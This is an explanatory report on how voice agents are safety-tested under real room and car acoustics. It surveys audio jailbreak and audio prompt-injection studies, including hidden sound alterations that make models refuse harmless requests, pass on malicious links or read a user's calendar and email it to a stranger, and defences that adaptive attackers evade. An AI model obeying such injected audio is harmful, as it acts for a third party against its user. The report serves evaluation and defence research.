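# Safety evaluation of voice agents under realistic acoustic conditions

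## How sound reaches a voice agent and what safety tests measure

A voice agent, such as a smart speaker or car assistant, takes spoken input and can act on it, for example by calling software tools or controlling devices. Safety evaluation measures how often these agents act on sound they should have ignored or refused, and how often their safeguards stop people who have done nothing wrong. The sound may come from the user, a television, or a third party who wants the agent to treat a recording as its user's instruction. The last case is called audio prompt injection.

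In a home or a car, sound crosses the room or cabin, mixes with other sounds, and passes through a microphone and several layers of processing before it reaches the agent. Many tests skip all of these steps. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR*, a benchmark for distant speech recognition, that the tests people use to choose between speech models still consist mostly of speech read close to a microphone. Some attack studies are done over the air, meaning that a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. But Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, that the physical settings differ so much between studies that the results are hard to compare.

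### From the talker to the action

A person talking to a smart speaker produces about 60 decibels at a distance of one metre in a normal voice, and about 70 in a raised one. Stefanakis, Kalaitzakis and colleagues (2025) used these reference levels to calibrate an artificial talker in *CAVEMOVE*, a collection of in-car recordings. A loudspeaker playing the same words reproduces some frequencies weakly and distorts others.

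The room then adds reflections and competing sounds, and the sound gets quieter with distance. The microphone loses a little more of the signal. To imitate consumer hardware, Saini and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies, which small devices barely capture, and added a faint hiss to simulate electronic noise.

The signal then goes to the front end, which cleans it up before the agent interprets it. Apple's *Optimizing Siri on HomePod in Far‑Field Settings* (2018) describes the front end of a shipped product in unusual detail. The speaker has six microphones, and its own music can reach them 30 to 40 dB louder than the voice of a user across the room. An echo canceller uses the playback signal to subtract the music. At high volume, the remaining music can still be 10 to 20 dB louder than the voice, so a neural network suppresses more of it. Further stages remove late reflections, reduce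 noise and separate competing talkers into different streams. Amazon's Alexa devices similarly combined the input from several microphones into a single signal that emphasised sound from one direction, according to *Realizing Petabyte Scale Acoustic Modeling* (2019).

This processing affects what a test result means. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition*, a tutorial by Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues (2020), describes a challenge with talkers two to three metres away. A strong recogniser alone got 22.2% of words wrong, but using several microphones and removing reverberation cut that to 6.14%. Recognisers have improved since, but the 15 leading systems that Saini and colleagues tested in 2026 still got an average of 29% of words wrong on single-microphone speech rendered with the measured acoustics of a real office. An attack test that bypasses the front end therefore tests a different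 system. It could overstate the risk, because the front end might remove a hostile sound as interference, or understate it, because the front end might recover a sound that a bare microphone would have lost. Developers also configure the front end differently, so two agents built on the same model may receive different sound. In OpenAI's interface for live voice applications, for example, noise reduction is off by default and has separate settings for near and distant microphones, according to OpenAI's *server events* reference page.

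Many assistants then wait for a wake word, the phrase that makes them start listening for a command. The detector can miss a real request or fire when nobody addressed the device, which is called an accidental activation. When the HomePod detects the phrase, it also scores each separated audio stream on how well it matches the phrase and sends the best one onward. With a second person talking, this selection cut missed wake-ups by 29 percentage points compared with noise reduction alone. A high score doesn't show that the speaker is authorized to give commands. Agents that listen continuously don't wait for a wake word, and Wang and colleagues note that ambient speech can then enter the conversation.

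How a voice agent processes sound depends on its design. In older systems, a speech recogniser converts speech to text and passes the transcript to a language model. The transcript omits tone of voice, the speaker's identity and background sounds, and it gives no sign that a word was misheard. However, a text filter can inspect everything the language model receives. An audio language model instead takes sound directly as input, either as a continuous numerical summary or as a sequence of discrete audio units. Both forms keep more of the original signal than a transcript does, including non-textual features. Wang and colleagues report attacks that work through these features, which a text-only safeguard cannot detect.

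Finally, the model calls a tool to turn down the heating, and errors from any earlier stage can affect that call. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents on practical tasks, a leading text model completed 85% of tasks. The best voice system completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. For most of the systems, moving from text to voice caused a larger drop than adding these realistic conditions. The tool call is also the last point at which software can check permission or ask for confirmation. Wang and colleagues stress that such a check is needed, because hearing a sentence correctly does not establish who said it, whether it was meant for the agent, or whether that person may give the order.

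### The standard model of sound in a room

Engineers usually compress the acoustic part of this journey into one line:

y(t) = (h * x)(t) + n(t)

Here t is time, x is the sound that leaves the source, and y is what the microphone receives. The term n is all other sound and noise at the microphone, such as a dishwasher running or hiss from the electronics. The term h is the room impulse response, which describes how the room changes a sound between one source position and one microphone position. A loud, very short click at the source would reveal h, because the microphone would pick up the click, then scattered echoes, then fading reverberation.

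The asterisk means convolution, which *Acoustivision Pro* (2026), a tool for analysing room responses, writes out as an integral:

(h * x)(t) = ∫ x(τ) h(t − τ) dτ

We can treat speech as a series of tiny clicks, each with its own strength. Each click at an earlier time τ sets off a full copy of the room's response, scaled to that strength. At time t, the microphone receives the sum of all the copies still sounding, so the end of one syllable overlaps the start of the next.

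The response has three parts. Direct sound arrives first, by the shortest path. Early reflections follow within roughly 50 milliseconds, and Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that speech with them is easier to understand than the direct sound alone. Late reverberation comes last, a diffuse tail that makes speech harder for both people and recognisers to follow.

The usual measure of the tail is reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, or to one millionth of its energy, after its source stops. Typical homes and offices range from 0.2 to 1 second according to *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025), and Haeb-Umbach and colleagues put living rooms at 0.3 to 0.7, but a living room in the *SoundCam* (2023) dataset, measured with nobody in it, came to 1.12 seconds. In the office that Saini and colleagues used, reverberation time fell from about 0.9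 seconds with bare brick walls to 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels.

The model makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for attack tests. First, it treats h as fixed, although people walk about and doors open. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues justify this by noting that an utterance lasts only a few seconds. When Saini and colleagues simulated a moving talker, word errors rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on average, a small increase compared with the effect of noise. Second, the model assumes that loudspeakers and microphones are linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Roebben, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *HIDVAS*, a set of recordings made for hearing-aid research, by playing speech in two rooms and comparing the recordings with the model's predictions. On average the signal was more than 14 dB above the error, so the error had around 4%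 of the signal's energy or less. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the main loudspeakers were studio monitors, and a cheap speaker at full volume would presumably fit the model less well.

### Distance, noise and a worked example

Signal-to-noise ratio is the level of the wanted sound relative to everything else, in decibels, at a stated position:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 log₁₀ (energy of wanted sound / energy of everything else)

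When both levels are already in decibels, this is a subtraction. The stated position is essential, as a short calculation shows. In open air, sound from a small source loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Take a talker at 60 dB at one metre, in a room with 45 dB of steady background noise:

| Distance to microphone | Direct speech | Background noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
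| 1 m | 60 dB | 45 dB | 15 dB |
| 2 m | 54 dB | 45 dB | 9 dB |
| 4 m | 48 dB | 45 dB | 3 dB |

These three ratios fall in the bands that Saini and colleagues labelled high, mid and low. Across their 15 leading systems, average word error rates in those bands were 10.1%, 20.5% and 41.3%, compared with 4.4% for clean speech close up. Moving the source of a sound a few steps can determine whether a command works, or whether a hostile sound does.

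Sound levels in real rooms do not match the table exactly, because it counts only the direct path. In a given room, the energy in the reverberant tail depends on the source's power and hardly at all on the microphone's position. As a listener backs away, the direct sound weakens while the tail stays at about the same level, so the total drops by less than 6 dB per doubling of distance. In one 7 by 6 metre room measured for the *BRUDEX Database* (2023), the direct sound was typically 3.5 dB stronger than the reflections when the reverberation time was 0.31 seconds, and 4 dB weaker when it was 1.3 seconds. If the reflections were also 4 dB stronger than the direct sound at the four-metre position above, they would arrive at 52 dB and raise the total from 48 to about 53.5 dB.

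The calculated signal-to-noise ratio would then be 8.5 dB instead of 3 dB. The recogniser would not get the full benefit, because part of the added energy is late reverberation, which blurs speech. Saini and colleagues found levels set at the source to be a poor guide, so they measured the ratio at the microphone, with all reflections included, and only while someone was speaking. Readers can learn little from a ratio about how hard the speech was to hear unless they know where and how it was measured.

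### A living room and a car cabin

A car cabin is small and irregular, with glass next to upholstery, and its acoustics change when a seat reclines or a window opens. *INFER* (Takawale, Roy and Brown, 2025) compared measurements from a Tesla and a vehicle mock-up with two sets of room recordings. About 99% of the impulse response's energy arrived within 50 milliseconds in the cars, compared with 72% in the rooms. So a cabin has very little late reverberation. Its reflections arrive almost immediately and are nearly as strong as the direct sound, and they boost some frequencies and cancel others far more sharply than reflections in a room do.

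Noise is the greater difficulty in a car. Stefanakis and colleagues measured four cars with an artificial talker in the driver's seat, speaking at normal effort. With the car parked, the windows shut and the fan off, the signal-to-noise ratio was 16 to 22 dB. At 70 km/h with the windows still shut, it was between −3.4 and 1.0 dB, so the noise was about as loud as the voice or louder. At 110 km/h with the front windows open, it fell to between −13 and −17 dB. In one parked car, the fan alone brought the ratio down to −14.3 dB at its highest setting. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because people raise their voices in noise and the artificial talker did not.

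A living room is usually quieter than a moving car, but its noise is less predictable. At constant speed, a car's tyres, wind and fan make a fairly steady noise, interrupted by horns or passing lorries. In a living room, televisions, kitchen appliances and other conversations start and stop without warning. This noise is often speech, which is the worst kind of interference for a device that has to detect speech.

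Microphone placement also differs between homes and cars. A smart speaker may stand against a wall or in the middle of the room, several metres from a user who could be anywhere. In a car, the seats fix the distance between talker and microphone. The recordings for *The ISCSLP 2022 Intelligent Cockpit Speech Recognition Challenge (ICSRC)* (2022) used a microphone on the display about half a metre from the talker, while *AISHELL-5* (2025) placed one above each of the four door handles, with two to four people talking. This regular layout gives a car system a better chance of working out which seat a voice came from. A home device has no fixed seating to rely on, and the number of guests can vary.

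### What the numbers count

The standard measure of recognition is word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. If "turn the heating down in the hall" is transcribed as "turn the eating down the hall", there is one substitution and one deletion in seven words, or 29%. All words count equally, which is a problem for safety because dropping "not" from "do not unlock the door" gives an error rate of only 20% but reverses the instruction. The rate can also exceed 100% when a recogniser adds words that nobody spoke. In the noisiest condition that Saini and colleagues tested, one small model reached 137% because it produced repeated phrases and whole made-up sentences during stretches with little or no speech. In a voice agent, such text would go straight to the component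 that takes actions.

Two further rates describe attacks and safeguards:

attack success rate = trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs / all attack trials

false positive rate = harmless inputs wrongly blocked / all harmless inputs

Even with a false positive rate of 3%, a household that gives 50 commands a day would get an average of three false positives every two days. Small samples also need care, because an attack that fails in all of 20 trials could still have a true success rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

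The attack success rate has a deeper problem, which becomes clear when it is split into steps:

attack success rate = P(agent wakes) × P(it understands, once awake) × P(it carries out the request, once understood)

Only the last factor, how often the agent obeys a request it has understood, reflects judgement or a safeguard. Suppose one agent always wakes, understands a quarter of hostile requests and obeys 80% of those, while another always wakes, understands every request and obeys 20%. Both have an attack success rate of 20%, but the first agent's rate is low because it fails to understand most requests, and a better microphone or a quieter room could raise it to 80%. For the same reason, a rate near zero in a noisy room may mean only that the model understood nothing.

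To tell whether an attack was resisted or just not picked up, testers can also play harmless commands from the same place, at the same level and in the same noise, and report how many the agent carries out. If it carries out 90% of the harmless commands and 5% of the attacks, something is resisting the attacks. If it carries out only 6% of the harmless commands, the test gives almost no evidence about safety. Apple's engineers had a similar problem when they compared designs for the HomePod. They measured word error rates on the commands that woke the device, but those commands differed from design to design, so they also reported the missed wake-ups.

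### Four grades of test

Published tests differ in how much of the path from talker to action they include, and they fall into four grades:

| Grade | What the testers do | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Feed a recording straight into the model, sometimes with noise mixed in | Room, loudspeaker, microphone, front end, wake word |
| Simulated room | Convolve the recording with a room impulse response, add noise, then feed it in | Loudspeaker distortion, the product's own front end, the wake word |
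| Laboratory playback | Play the sound through a real loudspeaker to a real microphone or device | Everyday noise, movement and placement |
| Shipped product in its normal setting | Test a device on sale, running its own software, in a home or a car on the road | Repeatability, and a view of which stage failed |

Some tests fall near the boundary between two grades. A test that uses an impulse response measured in a real room is still a simulation, because the test sound itself never travelled through air. A test of a retail smart speaker on a laboratory bench counts as laboratory playback, because the top grade also requires the device to be in its normal setting.

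The lower grades are useful because researchers can change one factor in a file or simulation, hold the rest constant and run thousands of trials. However, the resulting numbers don't carry over to a real kitchen. For *SQuTR*, an audio-file benchmark of spoken search queries, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed noise into synthetic English speech without modelling a room. Word errors rose from 3.3% on clean speech to only 7.8% at 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong. The low band in Saini and colleagues' simulated rooms is generally milder, at −2 to 6 dB, yet even the best of the 15 leading systems got 28% of words wrong. Reverberation is one reason for the gap, but probably not the only one. Most of the talkers in the simulated rooms were non-native English speakers, whereas Li and colleagues generated each query three times and kept the version that a recogniser transcribed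 most accurately.

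## Tests run on computers: audio files and simulated rooms

Much of the research on attacking audio language models takes place entirely on a computer, either with plain audio files or with simulated rooms.

### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions in files

Many file tests concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. *Audio Jailbreak*, by Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), introduced AJailBench, a set of 1,495 spoken jailbreak prompts in ten categories of forbidden content, made by converting written jailbreaks into synthetic speech. None of the models tested resisted consistently, and small distortions that preserved the meaning made them less safe. *JALMBench*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), has more than 50,000 recordings and tests 12 models against eight attack methods, four carried over from text and four designed for audio.

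Leaving out room acoustics is a minor flaw in jailbreak tests, because the attacker is the user, who can upload a file or speak directly into the microphone. It is a bigger flaw in tests of audio prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party whose voice may come from across the room or from a television.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind of attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, using a method they call AudioHijack. They altered ordinary recordings of speech, music and other sounds in ways that resembled natural reverberation. The attacker controlled only the recording and did not know what the user would ask the model to do with it.

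The tests covered 13 open models, which anyone can download and inspect. In five categories, the attacks were designed to make the model claim it could hear nothing, refuse a harmless request, state something false, pass on a malicious link or adopt a different persona. Each model was tested on ten target responses, each paired with 100 user requests that had not been used to prepare the sounds, for a total of 13,000 trials. A sixth category, tool misuse, covered the three models that could call tools. An attack in this category succeeded only if the model called the tool, wrote the call in a valid format and filled in the right details. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

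SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its coarse representation of sound. It has only 1,000 audio units, while two other models that use such units have more than 16,300, so an attacker has fewer options. This coarseness is a limitation of the model, and a successor that represents sound more finely could lose the protection. Voxtral-Mini resisted in a more useful way. When the attack tried to make it read the user's calendar and email the contents to a stranger, the model often asked the user for confirmation first, and the success rate fell to 59%.

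Attacks also succeeded less often when the altered passage was a small part of a long recording. In 97% of trials with a one-minute clip, a 15-second passage made the smallest model respond that it could hear nothing. With a ten-minute clip, this happened in 58% of trials. A short attack would presumably work even less often on an agent that listens for hours, although this test covered only one model and one type of misbehaviour.

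Chen and colleagues tested three models from Microsoft and Mistral on commercial services. They prepared the sounds on open models and sent them to the companies' APIs, with tools they had defined.

| Commercial model | Success across the six categories | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | 53–98% | 58% |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | 52–97% | 65% |
| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | 14–65% | 41% |

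The first two services run close relatives of the open models the researchers used to prepare the sounds. Voxtral Small is a larger model that shares only its sound-processing part with the open one, and attacks on it worked less often. Chen and colleagues also sent only sounds that had already succeeded on the open model, 50 per category, which favours higher percentages. On the open version of Phi-4-Multimodal, tool attacks had succeeded about 85% of the time. If the sounds that failed there would also have failed on Microsoft's service, the success rate for all the sounds would be about 50% instead of 58%.

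Most of the defences tested had little effect. A written warning about injected instructions lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points in most categories. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. A detector that monitored how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attacker knew about it and adapted. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using the model through an API may not have.

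### What file tests can and cannot establish

Chen and colleagues tested all the models, open and commercial, with audio files and ran no trials over the air. They left tests on phones, smart speakers and other devices to future work. Their results therefore show that someone who controls a recording can steer these models if the recording reaches them intact.

A file test reproduces fairly well the attacks in which audio reaches the model without crossing the user's room. For example, a user may upload a song and ask what it is, an agent may fetch a video from a web page, or the model may receive another participant's audio directly in an online meeting.

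Chen and colleagues' test on audio files is much less informative about a smart speaker that overhears a television. Their alterations had roughly a thousandth of the energy of the recording that carried them, and ordinary background noise can easily be stronger. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which is good for a living room, the noise has about 3% of the energy of the wanted sound, or 20 to 30 times as much as the alterations. The attack might not survive such noise, although a model can respond to a pattern that is weaker than the noise around it.

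The failure of one defence, however, hints that alterations might survive being played in a room. Chen and colleagues applied simple digital distortions, such as filtering and resampling, and looked for changes in the model's output that would expose an altered recording. The method did little better than chance, and they suspect that the distortions left most of the alteration in place. But a room adds echoes as well as filtering the sound, and the loudspeaker and microphone make further changes.

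Only physical playback can settle whether an attack works over the air. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested this way, varying the distance and angle of the attacker's loudspeaker. Playback is slow, however, so researchers often simulate the room instead. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on systems that identify speakers by voice, simulated all of its over-the-air trials because large physical tests are hard to carry out. The simulations included rooms of many sizes, with added white noise, music, overlapping voices and sounds such as car horns.

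### How software simulates a room

A room simulator calculates the room impulse response, h, from a description of the room.

The simplest common method treats reflections as mirror images. A lamp in front of a mirror appears to have a twin behind the glass. In the same way, an echo from a flat wall arrives as if it came from a second source, as far behind the wall as the real source is in front of it. A sound that bounces off two walls seems to come from an image of an image. In a box-shaped room, these images form a regular three-dimensional grid, and the impulse response is the sum of their contributions. Leaving out a constant factor, this is:

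h(t) = Σₖ (rₖ / dₖ) δ(t − dₖ / c)

Here dₖ is the distance from image k to the microphone, and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. The term rₖ is the fraction of the sound's pressure that remains after its reflections, and δ is an idealised click. Each image adds one click to the response, which is later and weaker for more distant images.

Suppose a talker and a microphone are two metres apart, and both are 1.5 metres from the same wall. The talker's mirror image is 1.5 metres behind the wall, so it is three metres from the talker. By Pythagoras, it is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 metres, from the microphone. The direct sound arrives after 5.8 milliseconds and the echo after 10.5. The longer path makes the echo 5.1 dB weaker. If the wall absorbs a fifth of the energy, the echo loses another 1 dB.

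The calculation is easy for one wall, but the number of images grows quickly. In a room of 50 cubic metres, about 420,000 images contribute during the first half second, so simulators often calculate the early reflections exactly and approximate the rest with a fading random tail.

Basic versions of the mirror-image method assume flat walls and an empty room, so they don't model how sound bends around a sofa or scatters from a bookshelf. They may also assume that each surface absorbs all frequencies equally. Many versions treat the talker as a point that radiates sound equally in every direction, although a person's voice is louder in front than behind, especially at high frequencies.

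Wave-based solvers deal with several of these problems. They divide the air into small cells and calculate how the pressure in each cell affects its neighbours at each time step. This reproduces the way sound bends around obstacles and the resonances that make some low notes boom in a small room. However, these solvers need a lot of computation. The cells must be much smaller than the shortest wavelength in the sound, so doubling the highest frequency requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. Extending a simulation from 1,000 to 8,000 hertz, which covers most of the detail in speech, takes about 4,000 times as much computation.

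Hybrid solvers reduce computation by using the wave method for low frequencies and mirror images or rays for high frequencies, and joining the results. At high frequencies, they therefore keep many of the simplifications of the image or ray method. Both wave-based and hybrid solvers also depend on the description of the room. If the figures for the curtains or the ceiling are wrong, the result won't match the real room, even if the calculation is accurate.

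Researchers can avoid these modelling errors by measuring an impulse response in a real room. The measurement includes the effect of every object present, even those a modeller might have left out. However, it applies only to one source position and one microphone position, with the doors and furniture as they were at the time. It also includes the frequency response of the measuring loudspeaker and microphone, which may differ from that of the equipment used in an attack. Researchers must also visit each room they measure, whereas a simulator can generate as many new rooms as they want.

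All of these methods still leave out loudspeaker distortion and, unless the researchers add a copy of it, the product's own front end.

### Testing attacks prepared in simulated rooms

In *IMPERIO* (2019), Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues made an early case for taking the room into account. Most earlier attacks on speech recognisers were fed in as audio files or worked over the air only in one fixed setup. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), for example, used a room simulator to prepare sounds but played them in an anechoic chamber. Such a chamber absorbs reflections, so an attack that works there may still fail in an ordinary room such as a kitchen.

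Schönherr and colleagues used the mirror-image method to simulate empty, box-shaped rooms and altered recordings so that they should work in many of them. They played the recordings through a real loudspeaker to a microphone connected to Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser. They knew everything about the recogniser but, in the main tests, nothing about the real room.

The researchers prepared 20 recordings for each condition and played each usable one five times. A recording counted as successful only if the recogniser produced exactly the text that the attacker wanted. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics and a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, two to five of the 20 recordings worked, depending on the version of the simulation. At 0.65 seconds, zero to two worked. When the researchers also tried to keep the changes below the threshold of human hearing, at most two recordings worked,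 even at the shorter reverberation time.

The attack sometimes worked in ordinary rooms too. With a clear path from loudspeaker to microphone, two of the 20 recordings worked in a lecture room and one each in a meeting room and an office. With the path blocked, none worked in the lecture room or the meeting room, but one worked in the office, with the loudspeaker outside and the door open.

The samples are small, so the best result, five out of 20, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. *IMPERIO* therefore shows that such attacks are possible in real rooms, but not how often they would succeed. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working recording.

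The researchers also tested whether tailoring the simulation to the laboratory helped the attack, and found no clear benefit. Across speech, music and birdsong, six of 60 recordings worked with the tailored simulation and six of 60 with a general one. The general versions came closer to the intended text on average. A threat model that requires the attacker to visit and measure the room would therefore underestimate the risk.

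Kaldi belongs to an older generation of recognisers. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) examines the same question with wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that processes raw sound. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the inside of the model. Protopopov generated more than 700 simulated rooms, each a box with one soft wall to represent a curtain and a smaller box inside to represent a sofa. For the physical test, a small portable speaker played the sounds to a laptop's built-in microphone.

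The best sound produced exactly the intended text in four of ten real playbacks. The preparation procedure moved to a harder setting only after the sound had succeeded in every simulated room, so real playback was more difficult than the simulation. The sound was also easy to detect because people heard the alterations as noise.

Without the room simulation, none of the ten playbacks worked, compared with four out of ten with it. That difference could have arisen by chance, so it is weak evidence on its own. The word error rates are more convincing. Here they compare the transcript with the text the attacker wanted, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The rate was 9% with the simulated rooms and 87% without them. In a second pair of conditions, the corresponding rates were 44% and 86%. Each condition involved only one sound, one loudspeaker and one microphone, so the study shows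 that modelling the room mattered in this case but not how much it matters in general.

### Eight million simulated attacks

Physical studies of this size cannot vary the room, the distance, the loudspeaker's position and the type of attack all at once. To address this, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) used a fast simulator alongside real-world tests in *Room for Error*. They ran more than eight million attack evaluations on two families of speech recogniser, Whisper and wav2vec. Playing that many trials through a single loudspeaker, at ten seconds each, would take two and a half years.

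Cullen and colleagues mainly criticize earlier work for simplifying away the acoustics. They argue that this hid how easily people nearby would notice an attack and how the geometry of the room would change it. When they accounted for the acoustics, word error rates rose by up to 94.5% in relative terms.

That figure is easy to misread. It does not mean that the recognisers got 94.5% of words wrong, or that 94.5% of attacks worked. A relative increase multiplies a starting rate, which in this case is presumably the rate under attacks that ignore the acoustics. An increase of 94.5% nearly doubles it, so the practical effect depends on where it starts:

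| Starting word error rate | After a 94.5% relative increase |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 19.5% |
| 40% | 77.8% |

The same relative increase could make a very good recogniser slightly worse or a poor one useless. The figure is also a maximum, so typical increases were smaller.

In *Room for Error*, a higher word error rate means a more successful attack, unlike in the two playback studies, where Schönherr and colleagues and Protopopov wanted the recogniser to write a particular sentence. The rate here measures how badly the attack disrupts the transcript. Disruption can be dangerous if it stops an agent from recognising "stop" or "cancel". But a garbled transcript seldom contains a usable command, so these results are of little use for estimating how often an attacker could make an agent unlock a door.

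With eight million evaluations, chance adds very little error. If all of them went into a single percentage, the margin of error from chance would be less than 0.04 percentage points. Running more trials doesn't correct errors in the simulator, though. If the simulated walls reflect too much sound, they do so in every trial, and more trials only narrow the margin of error around a wrong result. The physical tests therefore matter more to the argument than their number suggests.

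### A ratio for stealth and a ratio for strength

*Room for Error* also proposes a better way to describe how loud an attack is. Most studies use a single signal-to-noise ratio, which usually compares the energy of the speech with that of the attacker's added sound, as in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). A high ratio means a quiet attack. At 20 dB, the added sound has one hundredth of the energy of the speech. Using 20 dB as the limit, Xie and colleagues added disruptive sounds to speech files and raised wav2vec's word error rate from about 2% to 36%.

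One signal-to-noise ratio is enough for an audio file, because the speech and the added sound are already mixed. In a room, they start in different places and follow different paths to the microphone. A single ratio then has to represent both how noticeable the attack is to people and how strongly it reaches the device, which can differ widely. Cullen and colleagues propose the Dual-Form Signal to Noise Ratio, which separates stealth at the source from the effect on the target.

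A simplified example shows why this is useful. A user speaks at 60 dB, measured at one metre, and stands two metres from a smart speaker. The voice arrives at 54 dB. An attacker's loudspeaker plays a sound at 40 dB, also measured at one metre. Counting only the direct sound, which changes by 6 dB for each halving or doubling of distance, two possible positions for the loudspeaker give these results:

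| Attacker's loudspeaker | Ratio at the source | Attack level at the device | Ratio at the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m from the device | 60 − 40 = 20 dB | 46 dB | 54 − 46 = 8 dB |
| 4 m from the device | 60 − 40 = 20 dB | 28 dB | 54 − 28 = 26 dB |

The attack is equally quiet at its source in both cases, and a conventional report might describe both as 20 dB. But the nearer loudspeaker delivers about 63 times as much energy to the device. To deliver as much, the distant loudspeaker would have to play at 58 dB, nearly as loud as the user's voice, and anyone standing beside it would hear it. In a real room the difference would be smaller, because reverberation carries some of the distant sound to the microphone.

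With two ratios, a reader can see why an attack failed or succeeded, which a single ratio can hide. The reader can tell whether a failed attack was weak at the device or the recogniser withstood it, and whether a successful attack worked only because it was loud enough for everyone to notice.

Older results are hard to compare for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report average ratios of 29 to 30 dB for AudioHijack, comparing each altered recording with a reverberant copy of the original. Schönherr and colleagues applied the laboratory's measured response to both the original and the altered recording, to approximate what a listener there would hear, and averaged the ratio over short segments. Their results were mostly between 3 and 12 dB. AudioHijack's alterations look far quieter, but the methods are too different to show by how much. Neither figure measures how strong the attack would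 be when it reaches a device while a user is talking.

Even a carefully measured ratio is only a rough guide to what people notice. It counts all added energy equally, but a sound can hide a weaker one at a nearby frequency, so two alterations with the same energy can differ greatly in how audible they are. To find out whether people in the room would notice an attack, researchers also need to test it on listeners.

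## Playback experiments with real loudspeakers and microphones

Several teams have played hostile sounds through real loudspeakers to test whether audio language models still respond to them after they cross a room. In most of these experiments, a phone records the sound and the researchers give the recording to the model as a file. This setup includes a real acoustic path but usually leaves out the wake word, the front end of a smart speaker and the tools an agent would control.

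### Ten runs from one recording

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) prepared short noises to make Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, write text the attacker chose. The text was the assistant's wake phrase, either alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. The researchers had full access to the model's internals. When they fed the noises to the model as audio files, every noise worked in all ten runs.

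They then played noises from a Chromebook laptop, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and gave the recordings to the model. They compared five versions, each prepared differently for playback. Three never worked, including the unprepared one. Another worked in seven out of ten runs, and the best-prepared one worked in all ten.

The ten runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing its answer. Sadasivan and colleagues describe no repeated playbacks, so the 100% seems to measure how consistently the model responded to a single recording, not how often a new playback would work. They also don't report the distance, volume or room size, which would help to estimate that. The recording stopped working when they changed its sampling rate by 20%, although the original file still worked after the same change.

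"Success" here meant only that the chosen words appeared in the model's output. The researchers connected no calendar or bank account, and they acknowledge that they left out real wake-word detection and password checks on payments. If a product has a separate wake-word detector, a language model does not activate the product by writing the wake phrase.

In a second experiment, which included a user's voice, the laptop played the attack, a disruptive noise, alongside 25 clips of read speech. The researchers repeated this with random noise of similar strength for comparison. They measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every word it writes and rises as it becomes less certain. Perplexity averaged about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the attack. The attack's effect varied widely from clip to clip, and perplexity does not measure whether the model misheard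 anything important.

Without a comparison to clean speech played through the same equipment, a reader can't separate the effect of the attack from the distortion added by a cheap loudspeaker. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes this control in a test of a speech recogniser, with clean and attacked speech played to smartphones in the same indoor setting. The recogniser got 7.45% of words wrong on the clean playback and 78.23% on the attacked playback, so the equipment and the room explain only a small part of the errors.

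### A sound that follows the user's question

A third party usually can't predict what a user will say. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, allowed for this by playing a hostile sound just after the user had finished speaking. (Their study, which they revised in February 2026, is separate from the similarly titled one that introduced AJailBench.)

The experiment took place in a room of 10 by 4 metres with an air conditioner, a ticking clock, traffic noise and murmured conversation outside. One smart speaker played the user's question and another played the attack, from opposite sides of an iPhone that recorded both. The attack was meant to make the model give a rude refusal instead of an answer. Such a refusal would annoy a user, but it is much easier to cause than a tool call with the right details.

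The researchers tested eight open models, all from 2023 or 2024, with ten trials per question. They report both the share of trials that succeeded and the share of questions on which at least one of the ten trials succeeded:

| Distance | Successful trials, range across models | Questions with at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 m | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 m | 22–44% | 30–70% |

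The per-trial success rate is relevant to an attacker with one chance, and the rate of at least one success in ten trials is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Comparing the two also shows how correlated the trials of each question were. If each trial had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). At three metres, two models had a per-trial rate of 40%, but the attack worked at least once on only 66% of questions. For a third model, Qwen-Audio, both rates at two metres were 40%, which means that the attack either succeeded in all ten trials of a question or failed in all ten. When trials are this correlated, ten trials of one question give hardly more information than one, so the effective sample size is closer to the study's 50 questions than to 500 trials.

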